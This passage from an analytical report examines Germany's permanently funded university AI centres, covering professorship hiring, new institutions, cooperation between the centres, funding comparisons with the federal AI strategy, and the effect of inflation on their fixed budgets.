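Some of the professorships also had little to do with the strategy. Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, a November 2020 answer to the right-wing AfD, lists three routes to the target: a special Humboldt Professorship for AI experts working abroad, new posts linked to making the centres permanent, and general programmes open to all subjects. Of the 28 professorships filled by then, 15 came from a general programme for early-career professors that began in 2016, two years before the strategy. The government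 argued that leaving out established programmes would distort the picture. Including them is fair as a description of federal support, but the total of 100 therefore does not show how many posts the strategy added.

Katharina Morik, the Lamarr Institute's spokesperson, raised a different objection, telling Schmitz-Kuhl that Germany needed people who develop new AI methods, not "hyphenated" professors who apply AI in another discipline. The centres mainly work on methods, so their small share of the 100 posts supports her complaint.

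### Hiring since July 2022

ScaDS.AI has the clearest record. TU Dresden (2022) said permanent funding would bring up to 12 additional AI professorships and several junior research groups to the centre's two universities. The centre's page *AI Professorships* lists six people in such posts.

| Professorship | University | Held since |
|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy and Security | Leipzig | April 2022 |
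| Scalable Software Architectures for Data Analytics | Dresden | April 2024 |
| Knowledge-Aware Artificial Intelligence | Dresden | June 2024 |
| Machine Learning for Spatial Understanding | Dresden | June 2024 |
| Multimodal Machine Learning | Leipzig | May 2025 |
| Computer Vision | Leipzig | April 2026 |

By spring 2026 the centre had filled six posts, half its maximum. One of the six people started before the permanent funding began in July 2022, and the next started 21 months after that date, in April 2024. At the pace since then, the centre would fill the other six posts in late 2028 or early 2029, just as the current funding amounts probably expire. Permanent funding made the posts possible, but hiring has been slow. Morik called the search for the few available experts a "hunt" and said a place needs good people already to attract more.

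Growth at MCML is harder to interpret because the figures count slightly different things. MCML had more than 50 research groups in 2022, and according to its *About* page it now has more than 70 principal investigators and associates and over 350 junior members. A principal investigator may have already been a professor at one of the two universities before joining the centre, so the increase does not equal 20 new professorships.

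In 2022 the Tübingen centre planned eight new full professorships and 15 Max Planck research groups, according to *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*. It meant to fill them in partnership with a new institute of ELLIS, a European network for AI research. The Hector Foundation had promised 100 million euros for the institute, which opened in 2024. Hightech Agenda Deutschland names the state and the foundation as its funders. Appointments in Tübingen are weak evidence for the effect of the permanent funding, because several funders were pursuing the same goal there.

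BIFOLD has also appointed new professors, including Sebastian Schelter, who became a full professor there and at TU Berlin in June 2024 (BIFOLD, 2024). The University of Bonn has advertised *up to two Full Professorships (W3) in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, both tenured and linked to the Lamarr Institute.

Two other hires suggest that the centres recruit from the same small pool of researchers. The Lamarr Institute hired Katharina Eggensperger from the University of Tübingen and Matthias Feurer from Munich, where he held a Thomas Bayes fellowship at MCML. Feurer's move was partly a loss for Munich, but MCML had created its Thomas Bayes posts as fixed-term positions to help young researchers reach a regular professorship, and he left for a junior professorship.

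Permanent funding for a centre does not give most of its staff permanent jobs. MCML's junior research groups run for three years. Its job advertisement *Science Manager for Research Funding Acquisition*, for a post helping researchers win outside grants from January 2026, also offered an initial contract of two years. The professors and the institutions have gained much more planning security than the doctoral students and postdocs.

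### New institutions in Dortmund, Berlin and Leipzig

When funding became permanent, the Rhine-Ruhr consortium turned its ML2R project into the Lamarr Institute. It kept the same four partners but gained a larger budget and a shared research programme called "triangular AI", which combines data with background knowledge and context so that systems need fewer resources and give more reliable results. The founders named the institute after the actress and inventor Hedy Lamarr, partly to signal their commitment to women in computer science.

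According to the University of Bonn's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), Triangular AI was still the institute's approach three years later. This is consistent with permanent funding supporting longer research programmes, but an ordinary four-year grant could also have sustained one for three years.

BIFOLD's plans went further, because its agreement with the Charité was to make it a "cross-university central institute", according to BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"*. In April 2026 BIFOLD (2026) named three deputy directors, including Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon and professor of AI in medicine at the Charité. The co-directors are still Volker Markl and Klaus-Robert Müller, the TU Berlin professors who led BIFOLD in 2022. Meyer's appointment shows that the partnership is active, but the announcement does not mention the joint institute, so it does not establish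 whether the two institutions have completed the legal change.

BIFOLD has also set up an advisory board of four outside researchers, who serve for an initial three years. A permanent institute needs outside criticism because it doesn't have a grant-giver, the way a project does, to check its progress against an agreed plan.

Leipzig's half of ScaDS.AI belonged to the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science until October 2025, when it became part of a central institution open to researchers from every faculty, according to Leipzig University's *Central Institution Data Science Center ScaDS.AI Leipzig founded* (2025). Erhard Rahm, who had led the Leipzig side since 2014, handed over to Gerik Scheuermann and Jens Meiler for a four-year term. The centre has thus continued after one of its founders stepped down as director, whereas projects built around a single professor often end when that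 professor leaves.

Lower Saxony decided in 2022 to make its DFKI site permanent after a successful evaluation, according to Hightech Agenda Deutschland, but the state currently supports the site through a project on accessible AI that runs from 2024 to 2029.

### Research, training and computing

The centres' research programmes have grown. In November 2025, ScaDS.AI added a research group on automated aircraft design with the German Aerospace Center (DRESDEN-concept, 2025). MCML described three focus areas in 2022 and now lists eleven research areas, but Hightech Agenda Deutschland still lists three, so the eleven may largely be a finer division of the same work.

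Doctoral training now has more structure. At his last general assembly as director, Rahm named a graduate school among ScaDS.AI's main successes, along with new professorships, junior groups and a sharp rise in publications, according to *General Assembly in Leipzig*. MCML has a doctoral programme and pays for research stays abroad. One of its doctoral students spent April to August 2026 at Stanford University through its AI X-Change programme. A centre can start such schemes with project money, but it cannot promise a student who joins in the third year of a grant that the schemes will still exist when the student needs them.

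Other funders pay for much of the activity around the centres. The logistics company KION Group paid one million euros for a Lamarr professorship in Dortmund on safe autonomous systems, according to the Lamarr Institute's *KION Endowed Professorship*. According to the institute's *Excellent and Interdisciplinary*, Lamarr researchers also work in five Clusters of Excellence, which are large research groups that the federal and state governments fund through a separate national competition. The permanent funding did not pay for these projects, but it probably helped indirectly, since a stable institute is a more convincing partner in a grant application.

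The centres depend even more on outside programmes for computing equipment. Researchers at Bavarian universities, including those at MCML, can use BayernKI, a computing service funded by the state and federal governments. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Fraunhofer IAIS, one of Lamarr's partners, is helping to build an AI service centre around JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second). State, federal and EU money pays for it. A centre with a total budget of 20 million euros a year could not buy a machine on that scale.

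The division is less clear in Bavaria, where the state pays its half of MCML's budget from its technology programme, the HighTech Agenda. Bavaria might well have spent that money on AI anyway, but the federal agreement gave it a reason to put nearly 10 million euros a year into MCML and to keep doing so.

### Cooperation and competition

Stark-Watzinger's predecessor, Anja Karliczek, had set up an office to coordinate the six centres and put Morik in charge of it. According to Schmitz-Kuhl, Morik complained that the minister had not given the office enough money. She thought Germany could not work on AI at a large scale through personal contacts between professors alone. Competition for staff made the problem worse, since the centres presented themselves as a network but were trying to hire the same people.

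Müller was less worried. In the VDE dialog interview *We could achieve much more!* (2022), he said that politicians did not have to tell the centres to cooperate because good researchers did so anyway, just as readily with colleagues in Tokyo or Paris. He also did not think it wasteful for two German teams to work on the same problem, since the wish to be first drives research and often leads to cooperation later.

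Both have a point, because they were talking about different tasks. Müller's argument is stronger for choosing research topics, since a ministry is unlikely to know better than the researchers which idea deserves two attempts. It is weaker for shared courses, public relations or a common approach to hiring, which no single professor has much reason to organise. Müller himself agreed that a coordinated approach and a common public image would be useful.

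The centres now do more of this shared work. MCML's annual report for 2025 covers an all-hands meeting of the centres and has a section on its collaborations with them. On 27 November 2026, the six centres finished their first joint certificate course on responsible AI (Winter, 2026, *German AI Centers Jointly Train Researchers in Responsible AI*). Teams from different centres and disciplines taught the course. For example, MCML researchers covered algorithmic fairness, and a BIFOLD researcher gave a keynote on explainable AI, which makes the reasons for a system's output understandable. More than 40 doctoral candidates and researchers received a certificate from all six centres, which plan to repeat the course every year.

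That number is small compared with the 350 junior members at MCML alone. The course is still better evidence of cooperation than a joint logo, because each centre had to give up teaching time and recognise the others' work. It does not resolve Morik's complaint, which was about a national strategy and an office with the means to carry it out.

### Are the sums too small?

Müller told VDE dialog that his colleagues in Montreal received "at least ten times as much funding" as his own group in Berlin. He gave no amounts and did not say which institutions or years he was comparing. BIFOLD's federal project money had averaged about 8 million euros a year. If he was using that figure, Montreal received at least 80 million, and BIFOLD's new budget of 22 million would have narrowed a tenfold gap to less than fourfold. If he was already using the new budget, Montreal received at least 220 million.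 His remark is good evidence that a leading researcher felt underfunded, but it is too vague to show how large the gap was.

He said a top American university might have a hundred AI professors, while Berlin had only a handful. The shortage affects companies as well as research, because fewer professors teach fewer students, and German companies then lack people who could turn AI into products.

Schmitz-Kuhl's article also compared the 50 million euros a year for the university centres with the 5 billion in the federal AI strategy, which is 100 times as much. But the 5 billion was for 2019 to 2025, or about 714 million a year if spread evenly. The federal ceiling for the centres is 7 per cent of that. This excludes the states' matching 50 million because the 5 billion was federal money.

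The centres' share of the plan over the full seven years was somewhat lower because the permanent funding started halfway through. Three and a half years at the ceiling would cost 175 million euros. With roughly 110 million in earlier project grants, the total is about 285 million, just under 6 per cent of the plan.

Whether that is too little depends on what the strategy was for. It also covered supercomputers, company projects and other ministries' programmes, so the centres could not expect to receive most of the money. Morik was right to ask where all the money was going, but part of the answer was that much of it went unspent for a long time. In answer to a question from the Green politician Anna Christmann in September 2021, the government said that almost 3.5 billion euros had entered the ministries' budgets but that they had spent only 346.5 million. The centres were already using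 their grants by then, so their share of actual spending was probably well above their share of planned spending.

The states' science ministers took up the issue in January 2025. Wissenschaftsministerkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025), a joint position paper, calls the centres and the new professorships a good starting point but "by no means" enough. The ministers ask the federal government for a larger AI research budget, a national programme for computing infrastructure and a new scheme for early-career AI professors in all disciplines. They had an obvious interest in asking for federal money. Their proposed scheme would also create many of the "hyphenated" professorships that Morik considered less urgent, so there is disagreement about which kinds of AI professors Germany lacks, even among those who think it has too few.

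### A fixed budget and rising costs

The Joint Science Conference announced the centres' funding ceilings as fixed sums, without any yearly increase. In September 2025, the University of Bonn gave Lamarr's total until 2028 as around 126 million euros, the same figure the institute's funders had given three years earlier. The yearly payments could still rise within that total, but the funders had evidently added nothing for inflation, and the overall ceiling leaves them little room to do so.

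Other permanently funded research bodies have better terms. For 2025, the federal and state governments raised funding for the continuing work of the Leibniz Association's 96 research institutes and infrastructure facilities by 3 per cent (GWK, 2024). The increase follows a national pact on research funding. The academies of sciences received a comparable rise for their long-term projects.

The table shows how a 3 per cent annual rise in costs would affect a centre that receives 20 million euros a year. The last column gives the centre's budget if its funding rose at the same rate.

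| Year | Fixed budget | Its value in 2022 prices | Budget with 3 per cent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 million euros | 20.0 million euros | 20.0 million euros |
| 2024 | 20 million euros | 18.9 million euros | 21.2 million euros |
| 2026 | 20 million euros | 17.8 million euros | 22.5 million euros |
| 2028 | 20 million euros | 16.7 million euros | 23.9 million euros |

Assuming wages grow by 3 per cent a year, the centre loses about a sixth of its purchasing power over six years. Faster wage growth would make the loss larger.

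Slow hiring delays the pressure on a centre's budget, because the centre does not pay for vacant professorships. Once the posts are filled, savings would fall mainly on doctoral positions, junior groups and equipment, since a university cannot easily cut a tenured professor's salary. ScaDS.AI, for example, could fill its twelfth professorship at about the time its budget has the least purchasing power.
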